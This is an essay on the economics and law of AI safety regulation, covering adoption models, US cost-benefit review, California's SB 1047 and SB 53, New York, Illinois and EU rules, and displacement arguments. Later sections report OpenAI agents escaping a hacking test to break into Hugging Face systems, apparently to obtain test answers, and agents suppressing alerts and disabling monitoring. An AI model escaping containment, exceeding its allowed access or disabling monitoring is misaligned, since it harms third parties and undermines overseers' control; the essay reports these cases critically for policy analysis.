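Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a whole economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to go back. Society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster.

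In simplified form, the condition that Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) derive in their *Online Appendix* is that a sector should switch when

extra output this year ≥ μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the chance that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that the danger appears if it exists, η is the chance that the sector can't go back afterwards, and L is the total loss to a sector that is stuck.

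Suppose the new technology would add $10 billion a year to a sector's output, μ and λ are both 10%, and η is 50%. The yearly chance of getting stuck in a disaster is then 0.5%, so the sector should switch only if the total loss would be below $2 trillion. After about seven and a half years without a disaster, μ falls to 5% and the limit rises to $4 trillion. Adoption is therefore gradual, starting with sectors where a disaster would do less damage, and it typically speeds up over time.

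Faster progress can be a reason to adopt a technology more slowly. Suppose a stuck sector would lose $40 billion in the first year, and the yearly loss would then grow as fast as the technology improves. At a 5% discount rate, the total loss is $1.3 trillion if the technology improves by 2% a year, which is low enough for the sector to switch. If it improves by 4% a year, the total loss is $4 trillion, and the sector should wait. Faster progress also makes the technology more useful, so it justifies slower adoption only if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity.

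If every sector could return to the old technology after a disaster, η would be zero, and each sector should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. In this model, people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology, which makes waiting attractive. Guerreiro and colleagues describe another model in which people learn by using AI, so faster adoption can be better as long as it is reversible.

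Firms that don't bear all the damage will adopt the technology at the wrong pace. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that an earlier version of the paper favored combining a tax with restrictions on particular sectors. The model can't determine the values of μ or L for AI, and people who disagree about those values will disagree about how long to wait.

Other economic models deal with everyday failures, such as a travel company's chatbot giving customers bad legal advice. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider may spend too little on safety because its customers keep part of the gain. A minimum safety level increases this spending, but a strict one reduces profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had found, using an earlier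 model, that weak safety rules can make AI less safe. Tsoy doesn't find this, and attributes the difference to how the earlier model represented costs and to its lack of competing firms.

### Cost-benefit review in the United States

A US federal agency that wrote an AI safety rule would have to defend the rule's costs and benefits to the White House, and probably to a court. These requirements don't apply to laws that Congress or a state passes.

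President Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) reports that the order is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Federal Agency Rulemaking* explains that agencies must send an assessment of each "significant" rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. A 2023 order by President Biden raised the main threshold for significance from $100 million to $200 million a year, but President Trump has revoked it. A rule costing $500 million a year would exceed either threshold. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe, 2026) notes that Trump also extended the review to independent agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

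The budget office explains how to do the analysis in Circular A-4. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* recounts that the office issued a new version in 2023, then withdrew it in February 2025 and brought back the 2003 version. The 2003 version recommends break-even analysis when an agency can't quantify important benefits, which should help an AI rule. But it uses standard discount rates of 3% and 7%, while the 2023 version used 2%. A $1 trillion loss fifty years from now counts as $372 billion at 2% but only $34 billion at 7%. At 7%, spending $500 million today to prevent that loss would be worthwhile only if it lowered the probability by at least 1.5 percentage points.

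Other orders make benefits count for less. Under a January 2025 order, an agency has to repeal ten rules for each new one and save more than the new rule costs. To issue the $500 million AI rule, an agency would have to save more than $500 million elsewhere, however much harm the rule would prevent. An October 2025 memo cut the time for reviewing most repeals to 28 days. Shapiro writes in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memo also lets agencies skip quantifying certain benefits of deregulation, such as greater private freedom.

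The government has also begun to leave benefits out of its analyses because they are uncertain. The EPA gave uncertainty as its reason for omitting the value of health gains from its January 2026 rule on gas turbines. Issues in Science and Technology (2026) reports that the original proposal had estimated the benefits, using methods the agency had refined for a generation. The uncertainty about an AI disaster is much greater than the uncertainty about air pollution, so the same approach would count the costs of an AI rule and leave out its benefits.

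Repeals can look better than they are for the same reason. A July 2026 plan covering 702 rules projects $1.5 trillion in cost savings, according to Revell (2026) in *Trump admin maps out sweeping rollback of regulations*, but that total leaves out whatever protection the rules gave people. Farber (2026) wrote in *Regulatory Blind Spots* that agencies seem blind to key benefits of the rules they are rolling back. A single accounting choice can also change the result. In its analysis of repealing limits on vehicle emissions, the EPA counted only two and a half years of the extra fuel that drivers would buy, instead of counting it for the life of the vehicle. This turned a net cost of $180 billion into a net benefit of $790 billion, according to the Niskanen Center's *EPA's deregulatory claim doesn't survive its own cost-benefit analysis*.

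Courts have become more demanding of agencies. The Supreme Court held in *Michigan v. EPA* (2015) that no regulation is "appropriate" if it does significantly more harm than good. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Graham and Noe, both formerly of OIRA, argue that agencies must now weigh costs and benefits unless a law forbids it. That goes further than *Loper Bright*, which was about who interprets statutes, but some lower courts are moving in this direction. In 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down an FTC rule that had tripled the cost of the paperwork companies file before a merger, partly because the FTC hadn't shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs. An AI rule that mainly required companies to file reports would be open to the same challenge.

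A rule can survive a court challenge even when its effects are uncertain. In a case about mutual funds, a federal appeals court told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it still had to estimate a rule's effects as well as it could, choosing the most plausible estimate even if that meant guessing. An agency that only asserted that AI might cause a catastrophe would probably lose, but one that published a break-even analysis, with evidence that its rule could reach the break-even point, would be following the court's advice.

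A cost-benefit requirement could block an AI rule, but the president's priorities probably matter more. Fraas and colleagues point out that past administrations issued favored rules without adequate analysis. Congress can also cancel a recent rule by a simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency can't then reissue it in much the same form without a new law. Graham and Noe note that cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in this process, which Congress and President Trump used 22 times between January 2025 and early February 2026. They could cancel an AI rule this way even if it had a large net benefit.

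### Putting a price on lives

Some critics object to pricing lives at all. In *Priceless* (2004), Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling argued that a life isn't a commodity and that a dollar figure misrepresents what people lose when someone dies. They also distinguished risks that people choose, as when a construction worker accepts higher pay for dangerous work, from risks that others impose on them, as when a child breathes a factory's smoke. How much people will pay for safety also depends on how much money they have, so a poor person may offer little and still value their life as much as anyone else.

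Defenders of the method reply that a government makes the trade-off whether or not it writes down a price. An official who rejects a $500 million rule that would prevent 20 deaths has treated preventing each death as worth less than $25 million. Stating the figure lets people object that it is too low, or notice that another department is using one ten times higher.

The EPA's decision to stop pricing health benefits supports this reply. Legal Planet's *Is This the End of Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) observes that ending cost-benefit analysis here makes harm to life and health easier to ignore, though environmentalists might have welcomed its end in other circumstances. The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) adds that experience has increasingly shown that the method, once criticised as a tool for deregulation, can support protective rules.

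The reply doesn't answer the objection about consent. If an AI company's investors and customers gain $2 billion from a product that exposes everyone else to $1 billion of expected harm, the net benefit is positive, but the people who bear the risk never agreed to it. An analyst can report who gains and who bears the risk alongside the net benefit. But whether the gains entitle the company to impose that risk is a moral question, which larger gains don't settle.

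## What AI safety laws require, cost and achieve

State legislatures and the European Union have passed the main AI safety laws, and neither has to satisfy the cost-benefit requirements that a US federal agency would face. The American debate over these laws began with SB 1047, a bill written by State Senator Scott Wiener, which the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

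### The dispute over "reasonable care"

SB 1047 would have covered AI models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to keep a model from causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack that did at least $500 million of damage. They would also have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

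Supporters said the bill required little that was new. Negligence law already requires reasonable care, so a careful developer would mainly have had more paperwork. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, which Wiener softened after AI companies objected. The bill would have added a duty for developers to plan their precautions in advance, and a power for the attorney general to sue them if they caused a disaster or were about to. These additions could matter a good deal, because a developer that did $10 billion of damage might be unable to pay for it.

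Critics answered that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for such a new technology. Courts judge care partly by what is customary in a trade, and AI developers had few settled customs, so careful companies would have been unsure whether they complied, as is usual with a loosely worded standard.

Critics objected even more to liability for other people's modifications. Some developers, including Meta, let anyone download a model and retrain it. Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained responsible for a modified version unless whoever modified it had spent more than $10 million on computing. If someone spent $50,000 turning a downloaded model into a tool for attacking hospitals, a court could have asked whether the original developer had taken reasonable care to prevent it. A developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, so critics expected companies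 to stop releasing models this way, which would hurt the startups and researchers who rely on them. Supporters replied that a company can already be liable for negligence if it supplies a dangerous product to people it should expect to misuse it.

If SB 1047's supporters were right that the duty already existed, careful developers still had it after the veto. But few people had ever tried to enforce it against an AI developer, and the bill would have made enforcement much more likely. That would have been a real burden for a company unsure what a court would expect, even if the law itself hardly changed.

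Newsom instead objected in his veto message that the bill selected models by size and cost, although small specialised models might be just as dangerous. In Schauer's terms, Newsom thought the bill was under-inclusive, while most of its opponents in the industry thought it was over-inclusive.

### What the state laws require

After the veto, state bills on advanced AI shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). California's SB 53, also by Wiener, was the first to become law when Newsom signed it in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that tech industry lobbying weakened SB 53.

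SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the copy of the statute in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, how they reduce that risk, and how they protect the model from theft. A catastrophe means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The companies must also follow their framework, publish a report with each new model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They may not retaliate against employees who report dangers.

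Under SB 53, each company writes its own framework and chooses how much precaution to promise. The state can penalise a company for breaking its promises but not for promising too little. Suppose one developer promises to delay any model its testers consider dangerous, while another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both release such a model without delay, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. The law therefore gives careful developers a reason to make their promises vaguer. A company can also weaken its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

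Frontier developers with less revenue have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller ones face no fine for breaching these duties.

New York's RAISE Act originally differed a good deal from California's SB 53. *The new frontier*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and that the March 2026 amendment brought it into line with SB 53. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside audits of AI developers.

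Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers from 2028. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that an auditor will check whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the result and neither may have a financial stake in the other. Latham & Watkins expects qualified auditors to be scarce at first, because financial auditors know little about AI safety and AI safety researchers have seldom done formal audits. Large developers, including careful ones, will also pay fees to cover the state's cost of supervising them.

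The table compares the three state laws with the EU's rules for the most capable AI models.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Computing used in training | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 | Over 10^26 | Over 10^25 |
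| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

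Of the three state laws, only California's is in effect as of December 2026. All three cover very few companies. According to *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), by the accounting firm KPMG, only a few developers may currently meet the thresholds, but the number could grow quickly by 2030.

### The EU AI Act and its delays

The EU AI Act covers much more than the most capable models. It bans some uses of AI, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. It also regulates "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Companies that sell these systems must manage the risks, keep records, check their data and make sure people can oversee the systems. They usually assess their own product and declare that it complies.

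These high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed that the duties would begin in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay spares careful companies from paying for precautions that a later standard might reject, but it also lets careless ones operate without the rule for more than another year.

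This delay did not affect the duties for general-purpose models. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce any "systemic risks", protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Most of the large American developers signed it, but Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

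### Federal moves against the state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. According to Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, President Trump responded in December 2025 with an executive order that threatened the federal funding of states whose AI laws conflicted with national policy. Dunne credits the order with narrowing laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas, but it didn't stop California, New York or Illinois from regulating AI. An executive order can't undo a state law, which only Congress, a court or the state itself can do. In August 2026 KPMG said it was still unclear whether the administration would challenge the California, New York and Illinois laws.

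Congress could replace the state AI safety laws with a federal one. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would turn much of the states' approach into federal law, require large developers to use auditors licensed by a federal body, and override other state laws on the subject. Dunne considers its requirements stricter than the EU's, since European companies can usually declare their own compliance.

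Politicians who disagree about regulation in general have therefore settled on similar rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the foreign policy think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Even the American Enterprise Institute, usually sceptical of regulation, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules. Mandatory transparency also costs the companies it covers relatively little.

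### Where "17%" and "€400,000" come from

Critics of the EU AI Act have often said that it adds 17% to the cost of AI, or that it would cost a small company €400,000. Both figures go back to a 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Brussels think tank CEPS. For an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, the study estimated that meeting the Act's requirements would cost another €29,277, or 17%.

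The Center for Data Innovation, another think tank, used the study to forecast that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the study objected. The 17% figure applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of all AI systems. It also assumed that a company was not already doing any of the required work, such as testing its system or documenting how it worked.

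If high-risk systems account for 10% of spending on AI, a 17% cost on those systems is 1.7% of all AI spending. If their developers already do half of what the Act requires, the cost falls to 0.85%.

The €400,000 figure came from the cost of a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own standards. The CEPS study estimated that a system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The top of that range plus one year's maintenance is about €401,000. The Center for Data Innovation applied this cost to a firm with €10 million in turnover and calculated that its profits would fall by 40%. The warning is fair for a small company that sells a high-risk product and has no such procedures, but a medical device manufacturer needs a quality management system with or without the AI Act.

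Both figures have a baseline in which every company is careless, so they include the cost of precautions that careful firms already take. An analyst who uses them must also count all the harm those precautions prevent, or the rule will look worse than it is.

The Commission's own summary of its proposal gave much lower estimates for the same €170,000 system, of €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. All these estimates concern the 2021 draft, which had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and none is a measurement of what companies actually spent.

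### California's official estimate

A better documented estimate concerns a set of California privacy rules. The state commissioned an economic assessment before adopting them, and *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) analysed that assessment for the American Enterprise Institute. One rule would require businesses to assess the risks of certain uses of personal data. Another would require businesses to tell people when software makes important decisions about them, such as those on housing or jobs, and to let them opt out.

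The state's economists multiplied the hours of work by an hourly wage:

| | Risk assessments | Automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Hours per business in the first year | 120 | 240–360 |
| Hourly wage | $56.40 | $91.14 |
| First-year cost per business | $6,768 | $21,874–$32,810 |
| First-year cost for the state | $207 million | $835 million |
| Cost in each later year | $31–62 million | $125–250 million |

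The statewide totals depend on how many businesses each rule affects, which the economists didn't know. They averaged three scenarios in which the rules applied to 25%, 50% or 100% of the 52,326 businesses covered by the state's privacy law. Rinehart reasonably objects that the average hides the uncertainty. If every business had to comply, the automated-decision rule would cost between $1.1 billion and $1.7 billion in the first year. He also thinks the assumed wages are too low for small firms that would have to hire consultants.

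But Rinehart's ten-year totals seem to be wrong. He puts the official cost of the automated-decision rule at $18 billion to $28 billion and of the risk assessments at $4 billion to $7 billion, both discounted at 2% a year. At that rate, the yearly costs in the table add up to about $1.8 billion to $2.8 billion for the rule and $0.45 billion to $0.7 billion for the assessments. His figures are ten times as high, and so are his totals for the scenario in which every business complies.

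Rinehart also asked three AI chatbots to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. For the risk assessments, Claude and Grok gave 400 to 580 hours in the first year instead of the official 120, while ChatGPT gave 90 to 250. He uses a government audit to show that official estimates of paperwork are often poor, but the chatbots had no records of the time real companies spent either, so agreement between two of them is weak evidence that the state was wrong.

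The assessment also concerned an early draft. California narrowed the rules before finishing them in September 2025, so their actual cost should be lower.

A cost of billions of dollars spread over tens of thousands of businesses is a poor guide to the cost of SB 53, which covers only a handful. A closer comparison is a federal rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 and never put into effect. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to answer a government survey every quarter. The Commerce Department expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. That would cost around $750,000 a year in total, at the health department's standard value of about $149 an hour for a lawyer's time.

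Industry groups said the department had greatly underestimated the work, and one technology executive put the cost at up to $815,500 per company, or $12.2 million for all 15. A rule that costs $750,000 a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a $1 billion catastrophe, the smallest that SB 53 covers, by 0.075 percentage points. A rule that costs $12.2 million a year would need to lower that chance by 1.2 points. SB 53 requires more than a survey, so it may cost more than this, but the cost of the paperwork is tiny for companies with revenues of at least $500 million. Whether the law is worthwhile depends mostly on whether it makes anyone more careful.

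### Waiting until AI can do the paperwork

The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, has proposed a way to reduce the burden further. Legislators could pass an AI rule now but delay its duties until AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply, a condition the institute calls an automatability trigger. AI systems can already draft reports and run tests, and they will probably take over more compliance work.

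A risk assessment that needs 580 hours, the highest of the chatbots' estimates, costs $32,712 at California's wage of $56.40 an hour. If AI did 90% of the work at negligible cost, the remaining 58 hours would cost $3,271. Legislators might write a law that takes effect only once the cost falls below $5,000. A small firm would never have to pay the higher price, and the legislature wouldn't have to reopen the debate when the technology improved.

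This would help most with rules that fail because so many of the firms they cover are already careful and gain nothing from the paperwork. It would do much less to reduce the cost of the precautions themselves, the revenue a company loses by delaying a product, or the time outside testers need.

A trigger can also bring a rule into force too late. An AI system might become capable of serious cyberattacks a year before it can reliably write a risk assessment, and a rule triggered by the second ability would not yet apply when people needed it most. Someone also has to decide when the condition has been met, and companies that don't want to comply have a reason to say it hasn't.

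Low-cost paperwork can also help careless firms. A company that takes no precautions could have an AI system write a convincing but false report, and an agency would need better ways to check it. The AI system itself may also be unreliable. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had managed to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A company would be unwise to let such agents certify its compliance without a human check.

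### Whether developers keep their promises

Most large developers had published a safety framework before any law required it. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks by the end of 2025. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice, but it found that not all developers reported enough. So the duty to publish a framework probably changed little for most of the companies it covers.

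Requiring companies to publish on time and keep their promises could change more. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish the model's safety information until weeks later, although it had a published safety framework. A similar delay today would violate SB 53, which requires companies to publish a report on a model by the time they release it.

The first well-known accusation under the law came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework called for those safeguards only if a model could also act by itself for long periods, but it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. The dispute shows how hard it is to enforce a promise that a company wrote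 and can interpret in its own favor.

The fines in SB 53 are also small. If following its own framework would delay a developer's product by a month and cost it $50 million in sales, a $1 million penalty wouldn't deter the developer from breaking the framework, even if the state was certain to catch it. Under the EU Act, a developer with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, so a one-in-six chance of that fine would be enough to offset a €50 million gain. But the Commission has only had the power to fine these developers since August 2026, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

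SB 53 may still influence developers through publicity, as OSHA's press releases did with employers, or by encouraging employees to report violations. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalties, and employees may know about broken promises long before that office does. There is little evidence yet on whether the law has made any developer more careful.

Companies can also arrange their business so that a rule doesn't apply to them. Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian published a taxonomy of such strategies for the EU AI Act in 2025. They call the conduct "avoision", because it lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion, and they divide it according to what the company is trying to escape:

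- **The Act as a whole.** The Act doesn't cover AI that a company develops only for scientific research, so a company might describe a commercial project as research for as long as possible.
- **Particular duties.** Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some requirements, which gives a company a reason to call a model open when its license has important restrictions.
- **The stricter categories.** A company that sells software for screening job applicants can argue that it performs only a "narrow procedural task" and so isn't high-risk. The company makes this assessment itself, though it has to document and register it.

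The taxonomy describes what companies could do but doesn't estimate how many do it. French firms declared 49 employees when they had more, which suggests that the number could be large where a category is valuable and hard to check. Computing power is harder to disguise than a product's purpose because the bills for it run to tens of millions of dollars. This is an advantage of the simple thresholds in the state laws, even though they are a poor measure of danger.

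### An incident below the threshold

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. AI agents running on those models escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

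SB 53, California's law against catastrophic AI risks, had then been in force for half a year. But the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

That could happen because of how the statute defines a "critical safety incident". Loss of control over a model, or theft of one, counts only if it kills or injures someone. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 casualties or over $1 billion of damage. The last category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke such behavior. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and hurt nobody physically. A lawyer might argue that it still belonged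 in the last category because the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception, but the state evidently didn't read the law that way.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if either demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Wiener told Pho that the governor should have signed SB 1047.

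The public learned of the attack from OpenAI's own announcement on July 21, not through a reporting rule. In August, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was asking the state to toughen a law it had once opposed. By then, Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI (Alabama Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026), and a group of 15 attorneys general led by Iowa had demanded that the company stop such tests until it could show they were under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026).

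California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued OpenAI. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

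No court has ruled on the allegations. OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has identified, and that the company has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older and broader than SB 53. The unfair competition law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000, though it might count violations differently. The orders Bonta seeks could cost the company far more, because they would make it change its practices and give up any profits from them.

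Critics of AI laws can fairly point out that existing law was flexible enough to support a case, but the case came only after the attack. It also relied on the law of "unfair" business practices and public nuisance, which gives a careful developer even less guidance than the reasonable care standard in SB 1047 would have. Narrowing the AI law didn't protect developers from vague duties, because these older ones still apply to them.

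SB 53 limits who has to comply, which spares small companies, and what they have to report, which spares large ones. The limit on who has to comply didn't affect this incident, since OpenAI's revenue is well above the threshold for a large company. The limit on what to report kept the incident out of the reporting system, and it saves companies very little. If each report took 40 hours of a lawyer's time, OpenAI could have reported 80 incidents for about $480,000, roughly 0.1% of the revenue threshold.

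The loss is greater because SB 53's main purpose is to collect information. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Ziosi (2026) describes its purpose as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy, and says California will need to ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. A definition that requires deaths or a billion dollars of damage excludes near misses, which could help regulators learn how likely a catastrophe is.

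Under a much wider definition, the developers who test their models most thoroughly would report the most failures and might look the most careless, so some might test less. The state could also receive more reports than it can read, which was one of the EPA's reasons for deciding not to collect notices from every lead-paint contractor. California could avoid much of this by requiring a report only when a model gets into systems that belong to someone else. That rule would cover the attack on Hugging Face but not failures inside a sealed test.

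A reporting rule doesn't help if the developer doesn't know about the incident. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when a company discovers an incident, and according to the complaint, OpenAI learned of this one only when Hugging Face told it days later. A developer that monitors its models poorly will discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. The law would have to require monitoring to change that.

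SB 53 includes a process for correcting its thresholds. By January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law doesn't require this review for the definition of a critical safety incident.

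## Whether AI safety rules favour the least careful developers

SB 53 and similar laws bind some AI developers but not others. If obeying them slows a developer down, its customers, researchers and investors may move to a rival the laws don't cover. This is displacement, the movement of an activity from actors who obey a rule to actors who escape it. The EPA feared that its lead-paint rule would cause this. With AI, the developer that gains may also be in another country.

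The argument that AI safety rules do harm in this way has four premises:

1. Careful developers comply most fully.
2. Complying slows them down.
3. Careless or foreign developers gain ground as a result.
4. The outcome for everyone depends on how careful the leading developer is.

American politicians and companies usually make the argument about China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes several of them, including OpenAI, which warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

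A rule can be worth having even if all four premises are true, because displacement is only one of its effects. Suppose a careful developer has an 80% chance of being the first to build a very powerful system, and a careless one has a 20% chance. If the risk of disaster is 2% when the careful developer is first and 10% when the careless one is, the overall risk is 3.6%. The table shows how far a rule could reduce the careful developer's 80% chance before it did more harm than good.

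| What the rule does | Overall risk if the careful developer keeps its 80% chance | Fall in that chance at which the rule becomes harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Makes nobody safer | 3.6% | Any fall |
| Cuts the careful developer's risk from 2% to 1.5% | 3.2% | 4.7 points |
| Cuts the careless developer's risk from 10% to 5% | 2.6% | 33 points |

A rule that only gives a careful developer more paperwork is harmful if it reduces that developer's lead at all. If the rule also restrains the careless developer, it can make a disaster less likely even when the careful developer loses much of its lead.

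### Which developers escape

SB 53 applies to all large frontier developers, including careless ones. But it requires each company to keep its own promises, so a careful developer that promises more has more obligations to meet.

Most of the state laws don't apply to smaller companies, and states may struggle to punish foreign developers. But China has had its own binding rules for generative AI since 2023, which require a security assessment before a company offers a model to the public. Abiri cites a report that the assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by about six months. Approval seems to have become faster since, and regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025. The rules also require companies to uphold "core socialist values", so they may slow a Chinese developer without making its models much less dangerous.

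Some Chinese developers also take precautions that American critics of regulation don't expect of them. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that Moonshot, a Chinese company, had removed cyberattack material from its new model's training to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. No American law required the change, so developers outside US rules can still take care. Moonshot is also a prominent developer. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that in early December Kimi K3.1 Pro led an independent ranking of the models that anyone can download.

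But the precaution did not achieve much. Moonshot's previous model had scored 33% on the same test, so the new one is far better at hacking even without the material. Moonshot also released the model for download in November, and someone with enough skill and computing power could probably train it on what the company left out.

American developers aren't always careful either. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A rule that reduced OpenAI's lead over Moonshot would not clearly help a careless company catch up with a careful one.

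### How much the rules slow developers down

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated how much laws such as SB 53 would add to the cost of training a model. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, a similar nonprofit, at $5 million and $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, because it pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would be at most about a thousandth of the total.

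People who worked at AI companies told Alexander that most of the cost would come from complexity, staffing and delay. They suggested a figure ten times higher, at 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.

Alexander put America's advantage over China in computing power at ten to one, which he treated as a lead of one to two years. If American training runs cost 2% more, the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one. If the same relationship between computing power and time holds for small differences, that shortens the lead by three to six days.

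Rohit Krishnan, in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, replied that safety tests slow a whole company, because other staff have to coordinate with the people doing them. About 2,000 of Facebook's 80,000 employees, or 2.5%, work in its legal department, but Krishnan thinks the department slows the business by far more than 2.5%.

Krishnan's point is reasonable, but Alexander's 1% already includes a large allowance for this kind of friction, since the tests themselves account for only a tenth of that figure. The allowance is an informal guess, but the Facebook example doesn't offer a better estimate, because nobody knows how fast Facebook would move without its lawyers. Krishnan also accepts that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to justify the delay.

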